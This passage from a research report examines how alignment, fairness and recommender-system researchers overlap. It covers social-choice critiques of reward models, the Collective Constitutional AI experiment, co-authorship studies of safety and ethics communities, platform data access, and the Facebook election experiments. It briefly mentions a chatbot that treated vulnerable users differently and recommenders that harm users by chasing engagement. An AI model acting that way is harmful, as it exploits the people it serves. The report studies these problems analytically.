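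P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job to start a business. It could recommend a choice, give a balanced list of considerations, or refuse to advise. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the recommendation first, the balanced answer second, and the refusal third. The other 40 rank the balanced answer first, the refusal second, and the recommendation third.

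If raters compare only the recommendation and the balanced answer, the recommendation wins 60% of the time and its score is 0.41 higher. The reward model would learn the same difference from 100 undecided raters who each chose the recommendation 60% of the time, so its scores don't distinguish a divided group from an uncertain one. A chatbot trained to get the highest score will then recommend a choice to everyone, including people who share the views of the 40% of raters who preferred the balanced answer.

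The result changes if raters also see the refusal and compare all three pairs equally often.

| Answer | Share of raters who prefer it to the recommendation | Share who prefer it to the balanced answer | Share who prefer it to the refusal | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | – | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Balanced answer | 40% | – | 100% | 0.31 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | −1.24 |

Now the balanced answer has the highest score, though nobody has changed their mind and 60 of the 100 raters still prefer the recommendation. The reward model predicts that raters will choose the balanced answer over the recommendation 58% of the time, but only 40% do. The balanced answer gains because every rater prefers it to the refusal, just as the Borda rule favored the food bank that nobody ranked last.

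A compromise may well be the best answer, but the result depended on whether the developers happened to include refusals, and nobody deliberately chose a voting rule.

Vincent Conitzer and co-workers think developers should openly choose how to combine people's feedback. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that social choice theory can help decide who gives feedback, what kind they give, and how to combine and use it. Computer scientists had held regular workshops on social choice since 2006, but Conitzer and his co-workers found that little work in the field dealt with the alignment of modern AI. By 2026 there was enough for a survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, which includes proofs that some alignment methods break rules that people would reasonably expect a fair vote to follow.

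But a better rule for choosing one answer still gives everyone the same answer. A company could instead adapt the chatbot to each user, so that the 60 get recommendations and the 40 get balanced answers. However, this kind of personalization let Williams and colleagues' chatbot treat vulnerable users differently. A developer therefore has to decide which differences between users a chatbot may respond to. Responding to a preference for balanced answers seems harmless, but responding to a tendency to believe whatever the chatbot writes does not.

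Stray and colleagues had already recommended social choice theory for feeds in 2022. That alone doesn't show that their work influenced alignment research on language models, since both groups could have taken the theory directly from economics.

### Rules written by the public

Developers can also ask the public for general rules instead of ratings of individual answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives a full account of the experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project that participants debated at Stanford in 2023. The experiment used constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this method makes a model's values easier for the public to understand and debate than training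 on crowdworkers' choices does.

The 1,002 participants were a representative sample of American adults by age, gender, income and region. The survey company couldn't balance the sample by race. The researchers excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants submitted 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

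To choose among them, Polis divided the participants into two groups according to how they voted. Each statement's score was:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A contains 70% of participants. If 98% of group A and 70% of group B agree with a statement, it has about 90% support overall but scores only 0.69. A statement that 87% of each group agrees with has less support overall but scores 0.76. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second statement would enter the public constitution. This cutoff was a practical choice that gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

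Like some participants at Stanford, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, because a group that dislikes a statement can keep it out. But a minority can't get its own rule in without the majority's support. If 95% of group B wanted a rule and 60% of group A agreed, it would score 0.57 and fail. Revel and colleagues' method for ranking comments instead reserves places for what any large enough group wants. In a constitution, though, this could include rules that most people reject.

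The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, such as choosing the most respectful response. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities.

The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of the BBQ test, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which fits the constitution's emphasis on accessibility. The two models performed about equally well on general knowledge and on mathematics, where they scored 85.6% and 85.2%. People who talked to both found no significant difference in helpfulness. The difference in harmfulness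 was barely significant, and it isn't clear which model did better because the paper labels the scores as harmfulness in one place and harmlessness in another.

The public model was also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Its constitution called for impartiality, so the model may have followed the public's rules while reflecting the public's opinions less well.

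But the researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow specific principles. The link between the accessibility rules and the lower disability bias is therefore plausible but unproven. The experiment also compared only one model per constitution, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. And the researchers left the model, rather than the public, to decide what should happen when two rules conflict.

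This is a documented transfer from fairness research to alignment. Huang and colleagues cite Jacobs and Wallach and treat "a public's preferences" as a contested construct that they could easily measure badly. This idea guided decisions such as changing participants' wording as little as possible. They also presented the work at FAccT, the main fairness conference. The work's methods clearly meet the standard for a joint result. It is less certain that its authorship does, because the Collective Intelligence Project contributed expertise in public participation, which overlaps with fairness research but isn't the same thing.

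### Workshops in 2025 and 2026

Recent workshops have given people from these fields more chances to meet. One series concerns bidirectional alignment, the idea that AI should adapt to people while people also learn to question and adjust AI. Shen, Knearem and colleagues report in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2026) that a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received more than 100 submissions. More than 100 people filled the room for a session at CHI that year. The organizers started the series partly because they thought human–computer interaction researchers had been missing from alignment discussions.

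The organizers planned a three-hour workshop at CHI in Barcelona for April 2026, with short talks, posters and group exercises, followed by a shared repository and possible joint publications. The 2025 turnout shows that people were interested, but these plans don't show whether they later did research together. The series connects alignment mainly with human–computer interaction. Fairness is one of several values in the plan, along with agency and responsibility, that participants would try to turn into design requirements.

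The organizers do provide evidence that people have moved between the fields. Lama Ahmad, who was due to give a keynote, used to work on Facebook's Open Research and Transparency team, where she focused on elections and the social effects of platforms. She now leads partnerships and research on the risks and social impacts of AI on OpenAI's Safety Systems team.

Another ICLR workshop, on April 26, 2026, focused mainly on fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems* (Tang, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) brought together work on the methods developers use to align models and on AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The program lists 27 teams of authors, whose members include Ariel Procaccia, who works on social choice, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, who had written about language models with Krueger and Maharaj, two of the researchers behind the study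 of hidden incentives in recommenders.

The workshop treats the fairness of alignment methods as a research topic. Obvious cases to study include a reward model that doesn't reflect the preferences of 40% of raters and a chatbot that harms only 2% of its users. But researchers can test an aligned model for bias without working with anyone in alignment, so a paper's inclusion in the program doesn't show that the two fields collaborated on it.

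## How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

Two recent studies used publication records to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, the larger communities to which most alignment and fairness researchers belong. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-author links are between members of the same community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 95.4% of papers neither discuss the other field's positions in any depth nor combine its concerns with their own. The communities seem fairly separate, but both figures overstate what the studies measured, and neither study tracks joint work on proxy objectives.

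### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve venues. Four of the venues are general AI conferences, five cover language technology, and three specialize in ethics or safety, including FAccT. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. Many of the matches were irrelevant, so they used a language model to screen titles and abstracts and remove papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

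The keywords also decided each paper's label:

safety score = safety keyword matches ÷ all keyword matches

A paper with a score of 1 is pure safety, one with a score of 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Roytburg and Miller labeled authors the same way, using the scores of all their papers. They drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. Of these authors, 27% were pure safety, 22% were pure ethics and 51% were mixed. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed, so many of the mixed authors presumably wrote about the two subjects in separate papers.

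The main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two authors from the same community. It was 83.1%. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% lead to another safety author, and the figure for ethics authors is 68.2%.

A network of 1,000 co-author links can reproduce all three figures. Suppose 469 links join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 cross between the fields. Then 831 links (83.1%) stay within a field. Those links include 469 of the 638 that involve a safety author (73.5%) and 362 of the 531 that involve an ethics author (68.2%). If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 506 of the 1,000 links would still have joined authors in the same field, so the fair baseline for the 83% is roughly 51%.

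### What happened to the mixed authors

The example leaves no links for mixed authors, even though they make up half the network. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted these authors, but they can't have simply left them out, because homophily would then have been 100%. Under their definitions, a paper with only safety keywords can't have a pure ethics author, a paper with only ethics keywords can't have a pure safety author, and a mixed paper can have neither. Pure safety and pure ethics authors therefore never share a paper in this dataset.

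Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to the field they leaned toward. If so, every link between the fields involves at least one mixed author, and many of the links within a field probably do too. Their description of the 83.1% as collaboration between people who work exclusively in one field would then be wrong.

Researchers' labels also depend on the same papers that link them to their co-authors. If two people have two papers each, including one they wrote together, the shared paper links them and helps decide both their labels, so the labels will tend to match. Some homophily would therefore appear even if people chose their co-authors without regard to field. A better test would label each author in a pair using only papers the two had not written together, and it would probably give a figure below 83.1%.

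The keywords may also cause the opposite error, making too many people look mixed. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", which are common in fairness papers. "Transparency" is an ethics keyword and "AI transparency" is a safety keyword, so an abstract with the second phrase could match both lists. The 51% is evidence that many people don't fit neatly into one community, but some of them may count as mixed only because they used a common word.

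The two fields look less divided when measured by links between papers. Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author, and 71.2% of these links were between papers in the same field. Of the links that involved a safety paper, only 46.5% connected it to another safety paper. One person who writes a paper in each field creates a link between the two papers, even if the two sets of co-authors never meet.

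### What would happen by chance

To check their results, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of random network. In the first, they kept every link and shuffled the labels. In the second, they kept each author's number of links but changed who was linked to whom. They ran each version 1,000 times.

They used these comparisons to test whether the connection between the communities depends on a few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between pairs of safety and ethics authors, then counted how many of these chains passed through the best-connected people.

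| Share of safety–ethics chains through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 5%, after removing 200 well-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

A small group of brokers carries 88.1% of the chains, but almost all of this concentration arises because some researchers have far more co-authors than others, whatever their field. When the field labels are random, the same people still carry 86.4% of the chains. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is statistically significant but small.

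AI safety research also relies on a small share of its researchers to connect the rest. *What holds AI safety together?*, a post by social science PhD students, mapped the authorship of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Over 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often connect others. The students chose the papers by hand and warn that a different selection would change the network. Still, if a single field relies this heavily on a few people to connect it, the same pattern between safety and ethics is weak evidence of a divide.

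Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields extremely fragile, and write that removing well-connected authors makes it decay much faster than in the random networks. Their figures don't support this comparison. After 200 removals, the share of chains through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. After 100 removals, the top 1% carried no chains in the real network or either random version, probably because all of its roughly 46 people had been removed. The rise in homophily from 83.1% to 90.7% after 400 removals is better evidence that these authors are important.

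A further test measured how many pairs of authors a short chain could connect.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasize that a chain of up to five links connects only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels. But even fewer pairs of ethics researchers, 15.0%, are connected this way. Within five links, an ethics researcher is on average slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The apparent gap between the fields is therefore partly due to ethics researchers being sparsely connected to each other.

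The 21.5% baseline may also be too high, since even pairs within the same field fall below it, averaging 19.3%. One possible reason is that the shuffling gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who may have more connections. The clearest evidence of separation is at three links, where pairs from different fields are the least connected of all. At seven links, they no longer differ significantly from the average for same-field pairs.

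Safety and ethics researchers seem to prefer co-authors from their own field. The study is less convincing about how strong this preference is, and it gives little reason to think the connection between the fields is unusually fragile.

### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the papers themselves to study whether researchers read and answer each other's arguments, which co-authorship can't show. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the proceedings of FAccT and AIES, another ethics conference, from 2018, when both began, onward. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they built a set of 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 research organizations and other individual researchers. This set includes preprints, which Roytburg and Miller had excluded.

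In the revised version of the study, each paper gets two scores from 1 to 4, one for engagement and one for integration. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the disagreements between the fields, from never mentioning them (1) to being mainly about them (4). Integration is how far a paper brings the concerns of both fields into one framework, from staying within its own field (1) to building a joint method, problem definition or policy proposal (4). Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high or low engagement with high or low integration give four modes.

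| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | A test of whether a ranking could have come from a fair sampling process |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | Huang and colleagues' experiment with a public constitution |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | An argument that fears of losing control of AI assume it works better than it does |
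| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | An argument that dividing research into near-term and long-term concerns fuels needless conflict |

The percentages leave out 19 papers whose full text the researchers couldn't obtain.

The names of the modes suggest attitudes that the scores don't measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but they put any paper with two low scores in this group, including narrow technical papers whose authors had no reason to discuss the other field. They note that most of the group consists of such papers, so the 95.4% is not the share of researchers who refuse to engage with the other field.

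The study also has no baseline. Most papers in any field deal with a small problem and don't discuss how their field relates to its neighbors. Computing the same scores for another pair of neighboring fields, such as computer vision and computer graphics, would show whether 95.4% is unusual.

The count of critical bridging papers doesn't measure joint work either. Huang and colleagues' paper brought ideas from fairness research into alignment, but it counts as coexistence because it has little to do with the main concerns of AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told the scoring model that using the other field's concepts or methods does not count as engagement by itself. A joint result can therefore fall outside the 59 papers, and a single author could write one of the 59.

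The study also found that about 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. Most of the rest mention it only in passing. Ethics papers are more likely to reject the other field's approach outright (26 papers compared with 6), while safety papers are more likely to bridge the two (38 compared with 21). But among papers that refer to the other field, bridging is about equally common, at 5.4% for safety and 4.8% for ethics. Safety researchers may bridge more often largely because they mention ethics more often.

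### How reliable the scores are

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the papers based on their full text. To check its scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had not initially classed as disengagement, and 100 chosen at random from the rest.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Suppose two readers each give 90 of 100 papers a low score. They would agree on about 82 papers by chance. If they agree on 91, kappa is (91 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.5, so kappa can be modest even when two readers usually agree. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 for the checks on their filter, but this is the raw agreement rate, 111 out of 120, with no correction for chance.

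In the later study, kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh read the model's reasons and changed their own score if they thought the reasons justified it. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These changes may have corrected real mistakes, but a reader can also accept a plausible explanation for a doubtful score, so the final figures no longer compare independent judgments. The initial figures are a better guide to how often a careful reader would reach the same score as the model alone.

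The researchers also checked only 100 of the 3,364 papers that the model first classified as disengaged, about 3%, and the study doesn't report how many they reclassified. Even if the model was right about all 100, it could plausibly have been wrong about up to 3% of the whole group. That is about 100 papers, more than the total for critical bridging. Such errors wouldn't change the broad finding that most papers don't engage with the other field, but they might change the exact number that bridge the fields.

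### Values and robustness

Papers that engage with the other field deal with values more often than those that don't. Moral reasoning or ways to find out what people value come up in 31% of critical bridging papers and 31% of confrontational ones, but in only 10% of disengaged papers. Reward modeling appears in 25% of critical bridging papers and 38% of confrontational ones, compared with 10% of disengaged papers.

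Robustness, a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual or hostile, shows the opposite pattern. About 20% of disengaged papers address it, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers do. At the disengaged papers' rate, about 12 of the bridging papers would address it, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the scoring method probably produced part of this result. Under the language model's instructions, a paper that combines a fairness metric with a robustness technique doesn't count as integration unless it treats them as the concerns of two fields and connects them. Showing that a lack of robustness leads to discrimination isn't enough either. Yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 78 papers on keeping a system fair when its data changes, and one of the coexistence papers combines robustness, fairness and causality in a single metric.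 The result shows that people who work on robustness rarely discuss the relationship between safety and ethics, but not that the two fields have no technical problems in common.

Papers in the three smaller groups are more likely than disengaged papers to mention discrimination as a risk (42–50% compared with 35%), but less likely to contribute ways to measure or reduce unfairness (18–25% compared with 30%). Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but together they suggest that people who write across the divide mostly discuss which values and harms matter, while the engineering appears mainly in papers that stay within one field.

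### What the studies miss about proxy objectives

Neither study aimed to measure work on failed proxies, and their categories split that work between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller list "Goodhart's law", "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as safety keywords, and "attention economy", "political polarization" and "content moderation" as ethics keywords. Neither list includes recommenders. A paper about a feed that harms its users by maximizing clicks could therefore count as safety, ethics or mixed, depending on the words in its abstract. A paper like the health-cost study would probably count as ethics because it describes the result as racial bias, though its main finding is that the software predicted the wrong thing.

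Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use finer categories but divide the subject in a similar way. Their safety categories include reward hacking and specification gaming (97 papers) and goals or rewards that designers misidentified or specified badly (145). Their ethics categories include incorrect value encoding (195), the assessment of recommender algorithms' effects (44), and polarization and echo chambers (19). A paper could belong to up to three categories, but the totals don't show how many papers belong to both a safety and an ethics category among these. The researchers have released their annotations, so someone could count the overlap.

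Both datasets also leave out much of the work on recommenders. Roytburg and Miller don't include journals, preprints or RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems. The table shows whether some of the leading papers are in each dataset, based on where they were published. Place of publication doesn't settle every case, because some papers also had to pass a filter.

| Paper | Where it appeared | In Roytburg and Miller's data? | In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data? |
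|---|---|---|---|
| Milli, Belli and Hardt on inferring value at Twitter | FAccT | Very likely | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans on user tampering | AIES | Very likely | Yes |
| Carroll and colleagues on preference shifts | ICML, a machine-learning conference | Uncertain | Possibly, as a safety paper |
| Stray and colleagues' list of values | Preprint, then a journal | No | Possibly, as a safety paper |
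| Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X | *Science* | No | Probably not |

The first two are very likely in the earlier dataset because more than 90% of FAccT and AIES papers passed its filters, whereas only about 5% of ICML papers did. Whether the later dataset includes the two possible entries depends on how it covers Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, one of its 35 organizations, where several of the authors worked. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge came out too late for either study.

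A paper can be in a dataset without counting as a connection between fields. Kasirzadeh co-wrote both the later study and the paper on user tampering, which the study classifies as ethics because it appeared at AIES. The Twitter paper by Milli, Belli and Hardt is also an ethics paper by this rule, although it is a joint result. Under the scoring instructions, neither paper would get credit for engagement just for using ideas from alignment.

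A direct measurement would select papers by problem instead of by community. Researchers could collect papers about failed proxies from all three fields, whatever vocabulary they use, and label each author by their earlier work. They could then count the teams that cross fields and check who cites whom. Roytburg and Miller left out citations because it is hard to tell what a citation means, so their network can't show that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had read Jacobs and Wallach.

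## Why did shared work on proxy objectives stay limited?

Publication records show that safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart, but they don't show why. Several possible explanations predict different patterns. For example, if the main obstacle is platforms' control of data, research on feeds should suffer but research on freely available language models should not. If funding and careers keep the fields apart, they should stay apart on both subjects.

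### Platforms control the data and the experiments

Joint studies of feeds have come mainly from teams with someone inside a platform or a way to study feeds without the platform's help, as we would expect if limited access is the problem. Belli worked at Twitter when he, Milli and Hardt estimated what its users value, and Revel and colleagues worked at Meta. The large feed experiments without an insider relied on volunteers who installed browser extensions.

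Platforms have since lost some of the insiders who might have joined such teams. In 2021 Twitter set up a group called Machine Learning, Ethics, Transparency and Accountability to look for unintended harm and bias in its algorithms. Gizmodo (2022) reported that Twitter stopped using an automatic image-cropping tool after the group found evidence of racial bias. According to a former manager, the group also studied which content Twitter's algorithms amplified, and it pushed to give users more choice over those algorithms. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off all but one member of the group.

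VentureBeat reported that Meta also laid off a 50-person machine-learning research team that month, including nine people who worked on ranking and recommendations. By March 2023, AI developers were cutting back their ethics teams more widely, according to Fortune (2023). But Meta laid off 11,000 people and Twitter was preparing to cut about half its staff, so the closures don't show that either company singled out this research. No joint project with alignment researchers is known to have ended because of them.

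Outside researchers lost access to platform data soon afterwards. They had relied on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software request that data in bulk. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter withdrew its free research API in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year. Twitter had previously sold researchers a cheap sample of 10% of all tweets, about a billion a month. Nieman Lab reported that the most expensive new plan, at $210,000 a month, offered a fifth as many tweets for about 400 times the price, which works out to roughly 2,000 times as much per tweet.

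CJR (2023) reported on a survey in which researchers described more than 100 projects that they had canceled, halted or moved to other platforms. X, formerly Twitter, had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that had criticized its moderation. The journalist Sheila Dang reported that 104 of the survey's 167 respondents worried about legal action over their own data or findings.

European law has slowly restored some access. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the Digital Services Act has, since 2023, required large platforms to give qualified independent researchers access to data that is already public. Researchers who meet further conditions can apply through national regulators for non-public data, but that provision took full effect only in October 2025. Two months later, the European Commission fined X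 €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

*How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission had found X accepted only 4.7% of requests. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one non-profit access for research on the Hungarian elections. The non-profit had lost an earlier case about German elections because the court thought the group had waited too long to sue.

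In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promise of free API access and faster decisions. In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) doubts that the promise will last and notes that a public tracker of applications to X hadn't recorded any researcher getting direct access. In April, Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher beklagen Einschränkungen ihrer Arbeit durch Digital-Konzerne* (2026) reported that researchers seeking data from platforms more generally still faced complicated applications, long waits and incomplete data. The companies replied that they already cooperate with researchers.

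All this shows that platforms restrict research on feeds, but it is weaker evidence that they prevented collaboration between fields. When Twitter's API was free, researchers wrote thousands of papers with it, but few joint results came out of those years. An API mostly supplies posts, and answering the questions that the three fields share usually takes more than that. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*, points out that even complete platform data can show what a system did but not what it did to people. Research APIs are also incomplete, omitting about half of what users see on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's main feed.

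Researchers need an experiment to learn whether a ranking changed the people who saw it, and platforms controlled such experiments even before 2023. But safety and ethics researchers also work separately on language models that anyone can download, and platform control can't explain that separation.

### Different funders, careers and venues

Separate institutions could explain that wider pattern. Researchers who depend on different donors, publish in different places and look for jobs at different organizations have little reason to learn each other's methods, even when the data is free.

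AI safety has long had institutions of its own. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described a young field with no independent conference that had attracted philanthropies concerned with long-term existential risk. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examined the field's web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that these sustain a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. A student might find the community through a reading group, get career advice from it, take a job it recommends, and then publish on its forums. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their work to warn of monoculture, because the community relies heavily on trust and reputation.

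Funding is also concentrated. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. Donors from the same circle fund many of the programs that train alignment researchers. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet had little to gain from this criticism.

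Many safety researchers consider academic publishing too slow. The head of Apollo Research, a safety non-profit, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". In 2023 David Krueger, who had led the study of hidden incentives in recommenders, listed the reasons that colleagues outside universities gave for avoiding academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write the papers, and they were too busy. The first reason helps explain how separate institutions prevent collaboration. This separation also wastes effort, since researchers in language technology complain that newcomers from AI safety reinvent methods their field already has.

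Evidence about individual careers is more mixed. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked 93 safety and ethics researchers to rate, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), how much various obstacles had kept them from doing research with human subjects.

| Obstacle | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
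| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

The last two ratings are lower than we would expect if career incentives were decisive, but the survey asked about studying people, not about working with another field. Bo and colleagues also recruited mainly through the 2026 IASEAI conference, whose attendees had already chosen to mix with both communities. A few interviewees described strong pressure. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks, was fitting in the social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines significantly less often than sociotechnical and governance researchers.

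Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI is a partial exception. It paid for the audit of Twitter's ranking, and Stray led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge from there, so alignment institutions can support work on feeds. The example also fits the explanation, because joint work appeared where a single employer was willing to back it.

Researchers have documented the AI safety community's separate institutions well, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that there is hardly any comparable research on the ethics community. They suggest that funding and similar forces may be the main cause of hostility between the fields, but they didn't measure this. A funder could test it by offering grants only to teams from both fields and checking whether those teams kept working together after the grants ended.

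### Alignment researchers moved to language models

Recommenders were once among the few learning systems that millions of people used every day, which made them an attractive subject for alignment research. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, alignment researchers could instead study language models, which were closer to the systems they worried about most. If language models drew researchers away from recommenders, there should be fewer alignment papers about recommenders from about 2023.

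The incentives changed. The outlet Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a program that trains alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers believe they have to join a company to work on the best models, and that their work can feel less relevant without access to those models.

Cost has the same effect. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed said a computational paper cost under $1,000. Another had abandoned a study of how people interact with AI because it would have cost $300,000 and a major grant had fallen through. These figures come from two people describing very different projects, and the second required expensive neuroscience methods. Still, a feed experiment needs thousands of participants for weeks or months, while a language model can simulate the user, as it did for Williams and colleagues.

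Some researchers' careers fit the explanation. Carroll and Dragan went from modeling recommenders to testing chatbots, and Krueger and Maharaj went from recommenders to language models. But researchers often didn't leave recommenders entirely. Carroll, Dragan and Milli audited Twitter's feed in February 2023, and Stray and Milli worked on the five-algorithm experiment that began the following year. Language models also made experiments on feeds easier to run.

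Nobody appears to have counted how many alignment researchers stopped working on recommenders, so the size of the shift is conjecture. The shift also came too late to explain why there was so little joint work between 2019 and 2022. Some of the collaboration continued on the researchers' new topics. For example, the experiment with a public constitution drew on fairness research but did not involve feeds.

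### Doubts about whether feeds cause the harm

Researchers may also have stayed away because they weren't convinced the problem was serious. This was one of Rohin's objections to the 2019 forum post, and its writers later accepted that their evidence of harm was weak. If such doubts matter, researchers' interest should rise or fall with the strength of the evidence.

The most important evidence came from experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Outside academics and Meta staff designed the studies together, and the experiments randomly changed the feeds of users who agreed to take part. Meta did not pay the academics, who had the final say over what the papers reported. The first results appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

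In two of the experiments, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested a chronological feed (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*) and a feed without reshared posts (*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News But Do Not Detectably Affect Beliefs or Opinions*). In *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed people less content from sources that shared their politics. In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave the platforms for six weeks before the vote and compared them with people who left for one week.

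| Change | Platform | Length | Main effects | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | Less time on the platform; more political and untrustworthy content | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Facebook | 3 months | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources; less knowledge of the news | None detected |
| About a third less from like-minded sources | Facebook | 3 months | More from people with other views; less uncivil language | None detected |
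| Deactivated account | Facebook and Instagram | 6 weeks | Less political participation, mostly online | None detected |

The experiments greatly changed what people saw but had no measurable effect on how they felt about politics. This weakens the simple claim that ranking by engagement polarizes users. Removing reshared posts also made people learn less news.

But the results don't rule out small effects. Without statistical adjustment, an experiment that splits 20,000 people evenly between two feeds would miss an effect of 0.027 SD, the size that Stray and colleagues later found, about half the time. Three months is also short compared with the years that most participants had already spent on Facebook. And because these experiments changed only some people's feeds, they can't show what would happen if a whole platform changed.

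Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced the spread of untrustworthy news. For part of the experiment, the people who kept the standard feed were therefore not seeing Facebook's usual ranking, which makes the comparison harder to apply to normal times.

The studies also show how much such research depends on a platform's consent. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew what the company held, while the academics could ask only for data they already knew about. Wagner did not recommend the project as a model for future collaborations.

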